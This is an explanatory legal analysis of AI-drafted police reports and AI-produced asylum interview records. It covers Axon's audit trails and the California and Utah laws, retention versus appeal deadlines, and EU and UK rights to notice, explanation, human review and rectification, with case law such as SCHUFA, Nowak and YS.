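Axon now offers much better record-keeping. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (18 May 2026) describes a report that lists use of the software across a department. The audit trail records the officer, the recordings used, and the incident type and charge level she entered. If the settings blocked an officer from drafting a report, a supervisor can therefore see whether she changed the incident type to get around the block.

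American police forces can also keep the original draft, using a feature that Axon scheduled for December 2025 in response to new legislation. The feature is off by default and unavailable outside the United States, so European forces cannot use it. It saves only the unedited draft, so a reader can compare that draft with the signed report to see what changed, but not the order of the changes.

Even a saved draft may not show where a statement came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details before the software writes the narrative, and it includes them. The audit trail records that an officer added details, but Axon does not store what was added. If a draft includes a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, the error may have come from the software, or the officer may have added the knife. An officer can also generate a draft without selecting a recording, which may leave nothing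 to check the draft against.

Old settings can be useful evidence too. By default, a new user role in Axon's system lets someone draft from a transcript but not play the recording. If the signing officer had such a role, she could not have used that system to check the draft against the footage. An audit trail with no signature does not prove that a report contains no AI text, because officers can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature.

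No police department appears to have dropped Draft One because the tool did not keep drafts. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reported in April, before EFF's investigation, that the Anchorage police had decided against it after a three-month trial because it saved no time. The King County prosecutor's refusal also came before the investigation. Axon made the clearest change, after California passed a law that the old design could not satisfy.

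### California's and Utah's laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, in October 2025. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, is much shorter.

| Subject | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must name every AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote it fully or in part | The report must state that it contains AI-generated content |
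| Signature | The officer verifies that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that she read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No duty |
| Legal status of drafts | Only the official report counts as the officer's statement | No rule |
| Audit trail | The agency keeps a record of who used the AI and which footage, if any, for as long as the report | No duty |
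| Vendors | They may share, sell or use police data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order | No rule |

Under Utah's law, a defendant learns that AI helped write a report, but only California's law ensures that there is a draft for her lawyer to request. California's legislators improved the audit-trail clause as the bill progressed. *SB 524* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that required the AI program to maintain the trail. The final law gives this duty to the police agency, which a court can order to produce the trail.

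The vendor clause has a large exception that lets vendors access the data to fix problems, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system. A company could therefore read victims' statements to improve its product, even though it could not sell them.

California's law requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but does not require the police to keep it. The bill's author described "the saving of relevant audio and video" as a feature that products already had. Another section of the California Penal Code, 832.18, recommends keeping body-camera footage of an arrest for at least two years, and longer if the law requires it for a prosecution. A police force might therefore still have the AI draft and the signed report after deleting the recording that would show whether either was accurate.

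Axon lets agencies delete drafts automatically when they delete the footage, but warns them not to use this setting if their policy is to keep reports and drafts longer than the footage. A California agency that ignored the warning could break the law without anyone deciding to delete a draft.

The definition of a first draft, the initial text that AI alone produced, is also open to dispute. If an officer generates a draft, discards it, adds details and generates another, the agency apparently must keep the discarded one. California's definition of AI also mentions camera recordings and dictated reports but not typed notes, so a draft based only on typed notes may fall outside the law. Utah's law is broader here because it covers any law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI.

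Neither law settles whether the defence can see the logs, which Ferguson lists as an open question. He also notes that plea bargains resolve more than 95% of American criminal cases. A defendant who pleads guilty within days may never learn that a draft exists, however long the police keep it.

Utah tried to go further in 2026. As introduced in January, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police to publish their AI policies and safeguard settings, including whether officers had to edit a minimum share of each draft. A defence lawyer could have used this to see how a department had set up its software. A narrower substitute in February focused on publishing the policy. The Senate passed the bill with no votes against, but the House ended the bill on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to *Law Enforcement Artificial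 Intelligence Amendments* (2026) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In mid-2026, Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still named only California and Utah as states with laws on AI-written police reports.

### Reasons to keep recordings and reasons to delete them

Under the GDPR, a European authority acting as a controller may hold only the personal data it needs (data minimisation) and only for as long as it needs them (storage limitation). The Law Enforcement Directive has similar principles and requires time limits for erasing data or reviewing whether to keep them. Neither law sets a number of days for interview recordings, so how long an authority may keep them depends on what it needs them for.

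Where someone can challenge a record, the recording is still needed after the official signs the transcript, because it is also the means of checking that the personal data in the record are accurate. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR supports this view by letting a controller refuse to erase data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The authority also has its own interest in keeping the recording, which can prove that the transcript is right.

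Storage costs are a weak reason for deleting audio. The asylum office in the earlier example records 180 hours of interviews a week. At 64 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, a year of interviews takes up about 270 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary laptop.

Privacy is a much better reason not to keep recordings. A recording contains things that a good record leaves out, such as a child's voice in the next room or a remark about an illness that has nothing to do with the case. The office would have to keep everyone's recording to help the few who dispute a record, and a leak could expose all the recordings. Authorities may also find new uses for what they keep. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that police forces introduced body cameras for accountability, but the cameras have increasingly become tools of surveillance.

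Drafts carry another risk because they can contain false information about a person. A health worker told the same committee that an AI system had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after he mentioned "pine needles" in his yard. The draft would help the patient prove where the error came from, but a colleague who opened it by mistake might believe it. California's rule that a draft is not the officer's statement reduces this danger in court, but an office also needs to store drafts apart from the working file and mark them clearly.

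Privacy concerns justify strict limits on who can open a recording more than early deletion. An office can lock the audio once the record is adopted and open it only for a dispute, a quality check or a court. Early deletion protects privacy better, but it also takes away the affected person's best evidence, usually before she knows she needs it.

### Retention periods and appeal deadlines

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can end before an asylum office has decided a claim. The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation normally gives authorities six months from the date of an application to examine its merits, and up to six more in some cases. The applicant then has between two weeks and one month to appeal against an ordinary refusal, or five to ten days in some cases, such as accelerated procedures. The dates below are invented.

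| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2029 | The office interviews the applicant, and the software creates a transcript and a log |
| 15 July 2029 | The six-month minimum for the log ends |
| 3 September 2029 | The office refuses the claim, citing a contradiction in the transcript |
| 3 October 2029 | The deadline for an appeal expires, if national law allows a full month |
| 11 March 2030 | The court hears the appeal |
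| 6 May 2030 | The highest competent national court gives the final decision |
| 6 September 2030 | The four-month deadline for applying to the European Court of Human Rights expires |

If the office deletes the log on the first permitted day, it will be gone seven weeks before the refusal and almost eight months before the hearing. The Regulation separately requires the applicant's file to include an audio recording of the interview, so she should still be able to prove what she said. But it may be impossible to establish which version of the software wrote the transcript or who reviewed it.

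Article 26(6) offers a way to avoid this, because six months is only the minimum and the retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose. The asylum process continues until the last ordinary appeal, so the logs of a system that helps decide claims should be kept until then. The Commission could confirm this reading in its guidelines on deployers' duties. Until it does, an office can set the longer period in its own retention schedule.

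English criminal law already links retention to the case rather than setting a single fixed period. Under the 1996 Act's code, the police must keep relevant material for at least six months after a conviction and, if the court imposed a prison sentence, until the person's release. If an appeal is in progress at that point, they must keep it until the appeal ends. These periods are much longer than the 28 days normally allowed for seeking permission to appeal against a Crown Court conviction.

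An asylum office could adopt a similar rule and keep the recording, first draft, edit history and log together until the last deadline for a challenge has passed. If someone disputed the record before then, the office would suspend deletion until the dispute ended. Preserving these materials only after a complaint would be cheaper, but it would not help an applicant who first sees a false sentence in the refusal letter.

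Appeal deadlines do not suit records that people may read decades later. In England, local authorities must normally keep the case record of a child in care until the 75th anniversary of the child's birth. Keeping every recording of a social worker's visit for that long would be hard to justify. But someone who reads her file at 30 may find a statement attributed to her that she never made, with no recording left to disprove it. Before deleting the audio, the authority could let the child or her representative check the statements that mattered most to the decision. It could then note on the record who checked them, which statements were not checked, and when it deleted the recording.

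## Notice, explanation and a human decision

A saved recording helps people only if they know they have a reason to ask for it. The applicant in the asylum example will not search the audio for *pegó* ("hit") unless she learns that software wrote the transcript and that the office relied on it. EU law offers rights to learn that a high-risk system is in use, to have its role explained and to have a person decide. But often none of these rights applies when an official makes a decision using an AI-produced record.

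| Right | When it applies | Who must act | Main limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about people or helps to make them | Deployer | Law enforcement follows the Law Enforcement Directive instead | Complaint under Article 85; possible fine |
| Explanation: AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer takes a decision on the basis of such a system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer | Restrictions in EU or national law; no overlap with other EU rights to an explanation | Complaint under Article 85; penalties only under national rules |
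| Human intervention: GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller | A contract, a law or explicit consent can permit such decisions, with safeguards | Complaint to the data protection authority; court action |
| Human intervention: Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Software alone takes a decision with adverse legal effects or other significant effects | Police or other competent authority | EU or national law can permit such decisions, with safeguards | As under the GDPR, through national law |

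### Learning that a system is in use

Article 26(11) sets no deadline or form for the notice. Under Recital 93, it should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions involved and the right to an explanation. An asylum office should give the notice before the interview, so that the applicant can ask the interviewer to read important answers back to her. If the notice arrives with the refusal, the office has already used the false contradiction between "he hit me" and "he paid me" as a reason.

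The duty to inform people under Article 26(11) covers only high-risk systems. If the office's software flags doubtful statements, the office must tell the applicant. If the software only transcribes and neutrally summarises, it can be exempt, and the office then does not have to tell the applicant, although either kind of software could transcribe the same verb wrongly. Article 50 separately requires notice when people interact directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot that takes benefit claims, but this requirement probably does not cover software that silently transcribes a conversation.

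The GDPR fills only part of this gap. Controllers must tell people why they process their data, but the specific duty to disclose automated decision-making applies only when the decision is fully automated. An office could therefore write that it uses interview data "to examine your claim" and argue that it need not mention AI. The applicant could reply that the GDPR also requires all processing to be fair and transparent, though that principle is much less specific.

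Police have even more discretion over what they disclose. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, Article 26(11) refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires the police to make general information available, such as the purposes of processing and how to complain. They can do this on a website. Article 13 does not mention AI, and national law can let the police withhold further details to protect an investigation, so a suspect may first learn about the software from the case file.

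### Obtaining an explanation

Article 86 entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies even if an official made the decision, as long as she based it on the system's output. This makes it more useful for records than the GDPR's right to an explanation, which covers only automated decisions.

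| How the authority reached the decision | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|
| Software decided alone | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
| An official decided on the basis of a high-risk system's output | AI Act, Article 86 |
| An official decided with the help of an exempt or unlisted tool | Neither; the person relies on the general duty to give reasons and on access to her data |

Many transcripts and summaries fall in the last row. An asylum refusal must still give reasons, but the office can cite a contradiction in the transcript without mentioning how it produced the transcript.

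It is also unclear how much a decision must depend on the output. Article 86 uses the words "on the basis of", recital 171 uses "based mainly", and BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, uses "primarily based". An office could refuse an explanation by replying that its official relied mainly on the rest of the file. The applicant could hardly dispute this without knowing the system's role, which is what she is asking about. It would be fairer to require an explanation whenever the official saw and used the output, and to argue about its weight afterwards.

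A second gap arises when one body uses the system and another decides. Article 86 covers only decisions "taken by the deployer". If the police use a high-risk tool to assess a witness's reliability and a prosecutor then brings charges, the police, as deployer, can say that they did not take the decision, and the prosecutor may not be a deployer.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably gives nobody an enforceable right yet. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that Article 6(2), the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant could still argue that the right is already enforceable because Article 86 refers to the list directly and the legislators chose not to change the date on which Article 86 took effect.

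Even if a court accepted that argument, she would face Article 111(2)'s grace period for existing systems. It makes an exception for prohibited practices but not for Article 86, so it seems to delay the right to an explanation too. For now, a request for an explanation should also cite the GDPR and the national duty to give reasons.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on the GDPR's right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit too low. The firm that made the assessment did not properly explain it.

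The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could learn anything from it. The CJEU suggests that it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the controller believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

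The judgment's reasoning suits both rights, although the judgment does not interpret Article 86. Under either right, a person needs an explanation that she can use to dispute the decision. "An AI system assisted with your application" would not be enough. A useful explanation might be that software transcribed the interview on 15 January, that an official compared the transcript with an earlier one without playing either recording, and that the official refused the claim because the two accounts differed on whether the husband "hit" or "paid" the applicant. The applicant would then know which part of the recordings to ask for.

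It is harder to work out what different data would have changed for a record than for a credit score. A credit agency can enter a higher income and calculate a new score, but if an asylum office corrects a wrong verb in an applicant's record, a person has to judge whether her claim would then have succeeded. The office can at least disclose whether the contradiction created by that verb was its only reason for doubting her.

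Two pending cases could clarify Article 86. In one, Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a Sofia court asks whether a mobile phone customer can use Article 86 to find out how software produced the invoices, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) lists further questions, including whether the court can order the company to disclose its source code and whether the customer can demand human review. The law firm expected a judgment by mid-2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

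The second case, DZI (C-245/25), is closer to AI-produced records. An expert in a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers used software to help write his report and checked the software's calculations against his own knowledge. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert entered. The same Sofia court asks whether his check satisfies the right to an explanation. The check should not, because it can make a result more reliable without showing either insurer how the software reached it.

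The court also asks whether the expert must account for every calculation in the algorithm. EU Law Radar's commentary on the reference, *Case C-245/25, DZI*, argues that a yes would prevent courts from using most proprietary software, while a no would let the software licence determine how much the expert can explain. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests a solution in which the parties get an intelligible explanation and the judge examines any secret details. But the CJEU may not answer these questions, because the Sofia court also had to ask whether it could seek an interpretation of rules that did not yet apply.

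### When a person can demand a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so such a decision can be unlawful even if the person never objects.

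The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under all three, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Law Enforcement Directive has no exception for contracts or consent, which makes sense because a suspect is hardly free to refuse consent. But Article 11 of the Directive expressly requires only one safeguard, human intervention. The rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision appear in recital 38, so how far a suspect can rely on them depends on national law.

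Article 22 does not normally cover a transcript or summary, because an official later decides whether to refuse a claim or charge someone, after assessing the record along with other evidence. However, the credit agency in SCHUFA made a similar argument and lost.

### How far SCHUFA reaches

A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked the agency to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

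The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

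EU Law Radar suggests applying the same test to AI-assisted expert reports, by asking whether the court draws strongly on an output that neither the expert nor the judge generated. Under that test, a summary would easily qualify if a caseworker read it instead of a 50-page transcript. The purpose of Article 22 supports this, because an official who knows only what the software included in the summary has little independent basis for her decision, even if she spends an hour considering it.

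But strong reliance on a record can't by itself make it a decision under Article 22. Judges rely on transcripts more than on almost anything else in a file, so if reliance were enough, Article 22 would in principle prohibit automatic transcription in court. The score in SCHUFA also evaluated OQ and pointed towards a result. Recital 71 describes the decisions covered by Article 22 as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. A transcribed statement such as "She left the house at nine" doesn't evaluate anyone, however heavily an official relies on it.

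Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* would limit the judgment to its specific circumstances. The Verfassungsblog analysis (2023) points out that the outcome depended on the German court's factual finding about how banks used the score. Together, these points suggest it is reasonable to count an output as a decision only if it evaluates the person and the official nearly always follows it.

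| Output | Could it count under SCHUFA? |
|---|---|
| Transcript of an interview | Almost certainly not |
| Neutral summary that the official reads with the transcript | Very unlikely |
| Neutral summary that the official reads instead of the transcript | Arguable, but probably not |
| Summary that labels the account "inconsistent" | Possibly, if officials nearly always refuse such claims |
| Risk score that automatically determines what happens next | Yes, if the effect on the person is significant |

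An affected person would need evidence of how officials use the output. Suppose software labels 200 asylum accounts "inconsistent" and officials refuse 190 of those claims. This resembles the finding in SCHUFA, but the officials may have agreed with the label because the accounts were inconsistent. Suppose a later review of the recordings then shows that 20 of the labels resulted from transcription errors, and officials refused 17 of those claims. If officials refuse 40% of unlabelled claims, one would expect about eight refusals among those 20. The nine extra refusals suggest that officials followed the label even when the evidence did not support it.

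If this argument succeeded, an asylum office would need a law that authorised its automated decisions and provided safeguards. Article 22(4) also restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, including the political opinions, religion, health and ethnic origin that many asylum interviews cover. Without explicit consent, the office would need a law that served a substantial public interest and protected applicants' rights. It could avoid most of these requirements by removing the label and making officials read the transcript.

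### Human oversight and human intervention

Human oversight under the AI Act and human intervention under the GDPR both put a person between the software and the outcome, but they apply at different times and serve different people.

| | Human oversight | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and during the system's use | After an automated decision, when someone requests it |
| Who benefits | Everyone whose case the system handles | The person who asks |
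| Who acts | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | Someone acting for the controller |
| What they can do | Disregard or override outputs, or stop the system | Reconsider one decision |
| Scope | High-risk systems, even if officials make every decision | Automated decisions, even if the system is not high-risk |

A human reviewer also has different legal effects under the AI Act and the GDPR. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. But under the GDPR, real human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22. An office that adds a reviewer therefore keeps all its oversight duties, while the applicant loses her right to demand that someone else intervene.

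Human review is fair only if the reviewer has real influence on the decision. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary on SCHUFA, argues that human intervention must involve actual reflection, not just the appearance of it. European data protection authorities took a similar position in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

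When a person disputes the contents of an AI-produced record, the relevant data should include the source. Suppose the applicant contests her refusal, and a senior official with the authority to overturn it spends two hours carefully rereading both transcripts. He will still find "hit" in one transcript and "paid" in the other, and he cannot tell from them that the applicant is right. A junior colleague who speaks Spanish and plays ten seconds of the recording will find the error.

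The GDPR does not require a new reviewer, so the official who made the original decision could also review it. That is a poor arrangement because she would have to find fault with her own work. An office can assign someone else, give them the applicant's objection and the recording before they see the first official's reasoning, and have them write down what they checked. If the new reviewer changes no decisions in hundreds of cases, the office should find out whether they are able to change one.

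### Complaints

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be affected, so an advice charity could complain after seeing the same error in several clients' files. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and the courts, the authority will normally be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence.

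The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision on her case. If the authority finds that an office failed to tell applicants about a high-risk system, it may fine the office where national law allows, but the refusal will still stand.

A data protection complaint gives the individual more because courts can fully review the authority's decision on it, including whether it was right, as the CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA. But this route can take years. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU answered the German court's questions in December 2023. An asylum applicant may have two weeks to appeal, so she should file the appeal first and use a complaint to supplement it.

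### Reforms in the EU and Britain

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a Digital Omnibus separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. IAPP's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, an undated set of slides, treats the proposal as unfinished, and no final text appears to have come out by early December 2026.

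The change to the contract exception would matter more to banks than to police forces or asylum offices, which rarely have contracts with the people they make decisions about. The joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board may matter more for records, because the slides list AI decision-making among the guidelines' topics. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the final guidelines could follow by the end of the year.

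In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Controllers can make significant automated decisions more freely than before, but they must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. Similar rules apply to the police.

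The new wording makes the quality of human involvement part of the legal test, which should discourage rubber-stamping. It also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. If a regulation accepted a signature on an AI summary as meaningful, decisions based on such summaries would fall outside the new safeguards.

### The Home Office's summaries

According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group and a researcher at SOAS University of London, the British Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when it uses AI to summarise their interviews. Applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. The Home Office has also refused to disclose the language model's prompt, so nobody outside can check whether the model is instructed to summarise neutrally or to look for inconsistencies. Neither the summarisation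 tool nor the related policy search tool appears in the government's public register of algorithmic tools.

The legal opinion in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), which three barristers wrote in March, considers both tools. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, from the chambers of two of the barristers, reports their conclusion that parts of the current practice are likely to be unlawful, including the failure to inform applicants. Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*, from the third barrister's chambers, has a more cautious headline that presents illegality as a risk. A campaign group commissioned the opinion and no court has to follow it, but it gives applicants' lawyers an argument to test.

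The government's main defence is that a person decides every claim. A minister told Parliament in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the summaries against the original material. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. The briefing also reports that the Home Office admitted not following the principles in the government's AI Playbook and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Playbook was published in February 2025, after the pilots had ended but more than a year before the summarisation tool's full introduction in April 2026. The timing of the pilots therefore does not explain why the Home Office introduced the tool without following the Playbook.

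If caseworkers do read everything, their involvement is probably meaningful and the new British safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. If some rely on the summary alone, an applicant could argue that the safeguards should apply, but she would first need to know that there was a summary. The Home Office could tell applicants in one sentence of the interview letter. A lawyer could then ask for the summary and check it for omissions, such as the arrest of a cousin.

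If an asylum office in the EU used the same tool, and its summaries were neutral enough to qualify for an exemption, applicants there might be no better informed.

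## Correcting a record under data protection law

Data protection law applies regardless of how the AI Act classifies the software. The applicant whose statement "he hit me" was transcribed as "he paid me" can therefore ask the asylum office to correct the verb, even if the office never told her it used a transcription tool.

Her rights start from the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify, without delay, any data that are inaccurate for the purposes for which it uses them. This duty applies before anyone complains, so an office that finds *pagó* ("paid") in place of *pegó* ("hit") in one transcript has a reason to search the others. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies.

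### What "accurate" means for each kind of record

Whether a record is accurate depends on what it is for. In the CJEU case *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed the same examination four times asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers. The script was meant to show what he knew on the day, so his mistakes did not make it inaccurate. It would be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up two candidates' papers, lost part of his answers or recorded the examiner's evaluation wrongly.

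The same reasoning applies to what people say in interviews. Under recital 30 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the accuracy requirement in judicial proceedings concerns "the fact that a specific statement has been made", because statements rest on people's perceptions and cannot always be verified. If the woman told the police "He did not hit me that night" to protect her husband, a transcript that records those words is accurate even though he did hit her. Replacing "hit" with "pay" would make the transcript inaccurate, even if he also owed her money.

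| Record | Inaccurate | Not inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "Pay" where she said "hit" | Her own words, which she now regrets or which were untrue |
| Translation | "She did not hit me" where the speaker meant her husband | A clumsy sentence with the right meaning |
| Summary | A statement she never made | A shorter wording that she would not have chosen |
| Drafted report | A detail that the officer neither saw nor heard | The officer's honest impression that she seemed nervous |
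| Assessment | A conviction that belongs to someone else, used to calculate the rating | A "high risk" rating that she considers unfair |

A summary can also be incomplete. The asylum summary contains no false sentences, but it left out the arrest of the applicant's cousin, which is important for the summary's purpose of helping an official judge whether the applicant is in danger.

For AI-drafted reports, the most useful part of the Nowak judgment is its example of comments that do not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. If software writes that a suspect "became aggressive" and the officer never thought so, the report misstates the officer's view. But because she signed the report, her force can reply that she adopted the text and made that view hers. The suspect will then need her testimony or the first AI draft to show otherwise.

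The CJEU also noted that one sentence can be several people's personal data. The husband therefore has rights over the woman's statement about him, but he cannot have her accusation removed just by denying it, because the record that she made it is still accurate. He could ask for the words "he was at work" to be removed if nobody said them, although he might not want to.

### When a summary presents an inference as a statement

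Suppose the asylum applicant says, "After the police came, I stopped going to the meetings." Software that summarises the interview might turn this into any of the following sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | What it is | Can she have it corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant said that she had given up politics." | An inference presented as her statement | Yes, because she did not say it |
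| "The applicant appears to have lost interest in politics." | An assessment of her | Only if it rests on a wrong fact or misstates the official's view; otherwise she can ask to add her own account |
| "The applicant has no well-founded fear of persecution." | Legal analysis | No; she has to challenge the decision |

In YS (C-141/12 and C-372/12), the CJEU (2014) considered the internal "minutes" of Dutch immigration officials, which contain an applicant's details and the official's grounds for a draft decision. The court held that the details are personal data but the legal analysis in itself is not, because an applicant cannot check such analysis for accuracy and have it rectified. Treating the analysis as personal data would turn data protection law into a general right of access to administrative documents.

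Three years later, the CJEU held in Nowak that personal data include opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. This is hard to reconcile with YS, since an official who applies refugee law to an applicant's story is also assessing her, and the result affects her more than most examination marks affect a candidate. But the court did not overrule YS, and the two judgments are consistent if an evaluation of the person counts as her data while the application of a legal rule to her does not.

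The CJEU held in YS that personal data within a legal analysis remain personal data, so an office cannot protect every damaging sentence from correction by calling it legal analysis. If an official writes in a minute that an applicant is not credible because she said that her husband "paid" her, the applicant can have the quoted verb corrected, but not the conclusion about her credibility. That conclusion then stays on file without the reason for it, which gives her a good argument for an appeal.

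The first sentence in the table gives the applicant the strongest case. The words "the applicant said" make it a claim about what happened in the interview, so the recording can disprove it whether or not she had given up politics. The office cannot defend the sentence as a reasonable interpretation, because it is worded as a report of what she said.

The correction should restore what the applicant said. Changing the sentence to "the interviewer inferred that she had given up politics" would replace one error with another if the inference came only from the software. An official who agrees with the inference can record it as their own assessment, so the applicant knows whose view to dispute.

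### Getting a copy

The applicant cannot dispute a sentence she has not seen. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her find out whether an office holds data about her, why it uses them, who has received them and, if it did not collect them from her, where they came from. She can also get a copy of the data.

The GDPR expressly requires a copy of the data. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF (C-487/21), the CJEU held that the copy must faithfully reproduce the data, and that a person can have extracts or whole documents if she needs them to exercise her rights effectively. For example, she would need the exact words to spot a misheard verb in an AI-produced transcript, which a summary might reduce to "a dispute about money". In YS, the CJEU had accepted a full and intelligible summary of the data in place of the original document, but that case interpreted the older Data Protection Directive.

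A recording of her voice is also her personal data, so she can ask for the audio as well as the transcript. The office must protect other people on the recording, for example by removing a passage in which a relative describes an illness. It must be even more careful when the request comes from the husband, because he could learn from a copy of his wife's interview what she said and where she is staying.

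A person who requests her data does not have to explain why she wants it. In 2023, the CJEU held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted it to prepare a claim against his dentist (C-307/22). However, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request*, the court ruled on 19 March 2026 that a controller can refuse a request as abusive if it is made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR (C-526/24). A person who wants to check her interview for mistakes has a different purpose, even if she plans to use what she finds in court.

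The time limits in Article 12 are less helpful. The controller must respond without undue delay and within one month, but can take two further months if requests are complex or numerous. In the timetable used earlier, the office refuses the claim on 3 September 2029 and the appeal deadline is 3 October. If the office receives her request on 4 September, it can answer as late as 4 October, one day after the appeal deadline, or 4 December if it extends the period. She would do better to ask for the transcript and recording soon after the interview in January.

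### Asking for a correction

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. If the data are incomplete for the purpose they are used for, people can have them completed, including by adding a supplementary statement.

The leading recent judgment, Deldits (C-247/23), also concerned an asylum authority. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary recognised VP, an Iranian national, as a refugee in 2014. VP had relied on a transgender identity and on medical certificates that described VP's gender identity as male, but the authority registered VP as female. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery.

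The CJEU held that an authority must rectify such an entry if it is inaccurate for the purpose of the register. The authority can reasonably require relevant and sufficient evidence, but it can never insist on surgery. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), also reproduces the court's view that a member state can restrict the right to rectification only by a legislative measure, and that the Hungarian requirement appeared to be a mere administrative practice.

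An asylum office might have an internal rule that nobody may change a transcript after an official has adopted it. The rule sensibly aims to stop officials from quietly rewriting evidence. But unless legislation supports it, an office that uses it to refuse every correction has the same problem as the Hungarian authority. The office can instead protect the integrity of the file by adding a dated correction and letting only authorised staff open the old version. The old version may still matter because it shows what the official had read when she refused the claim.

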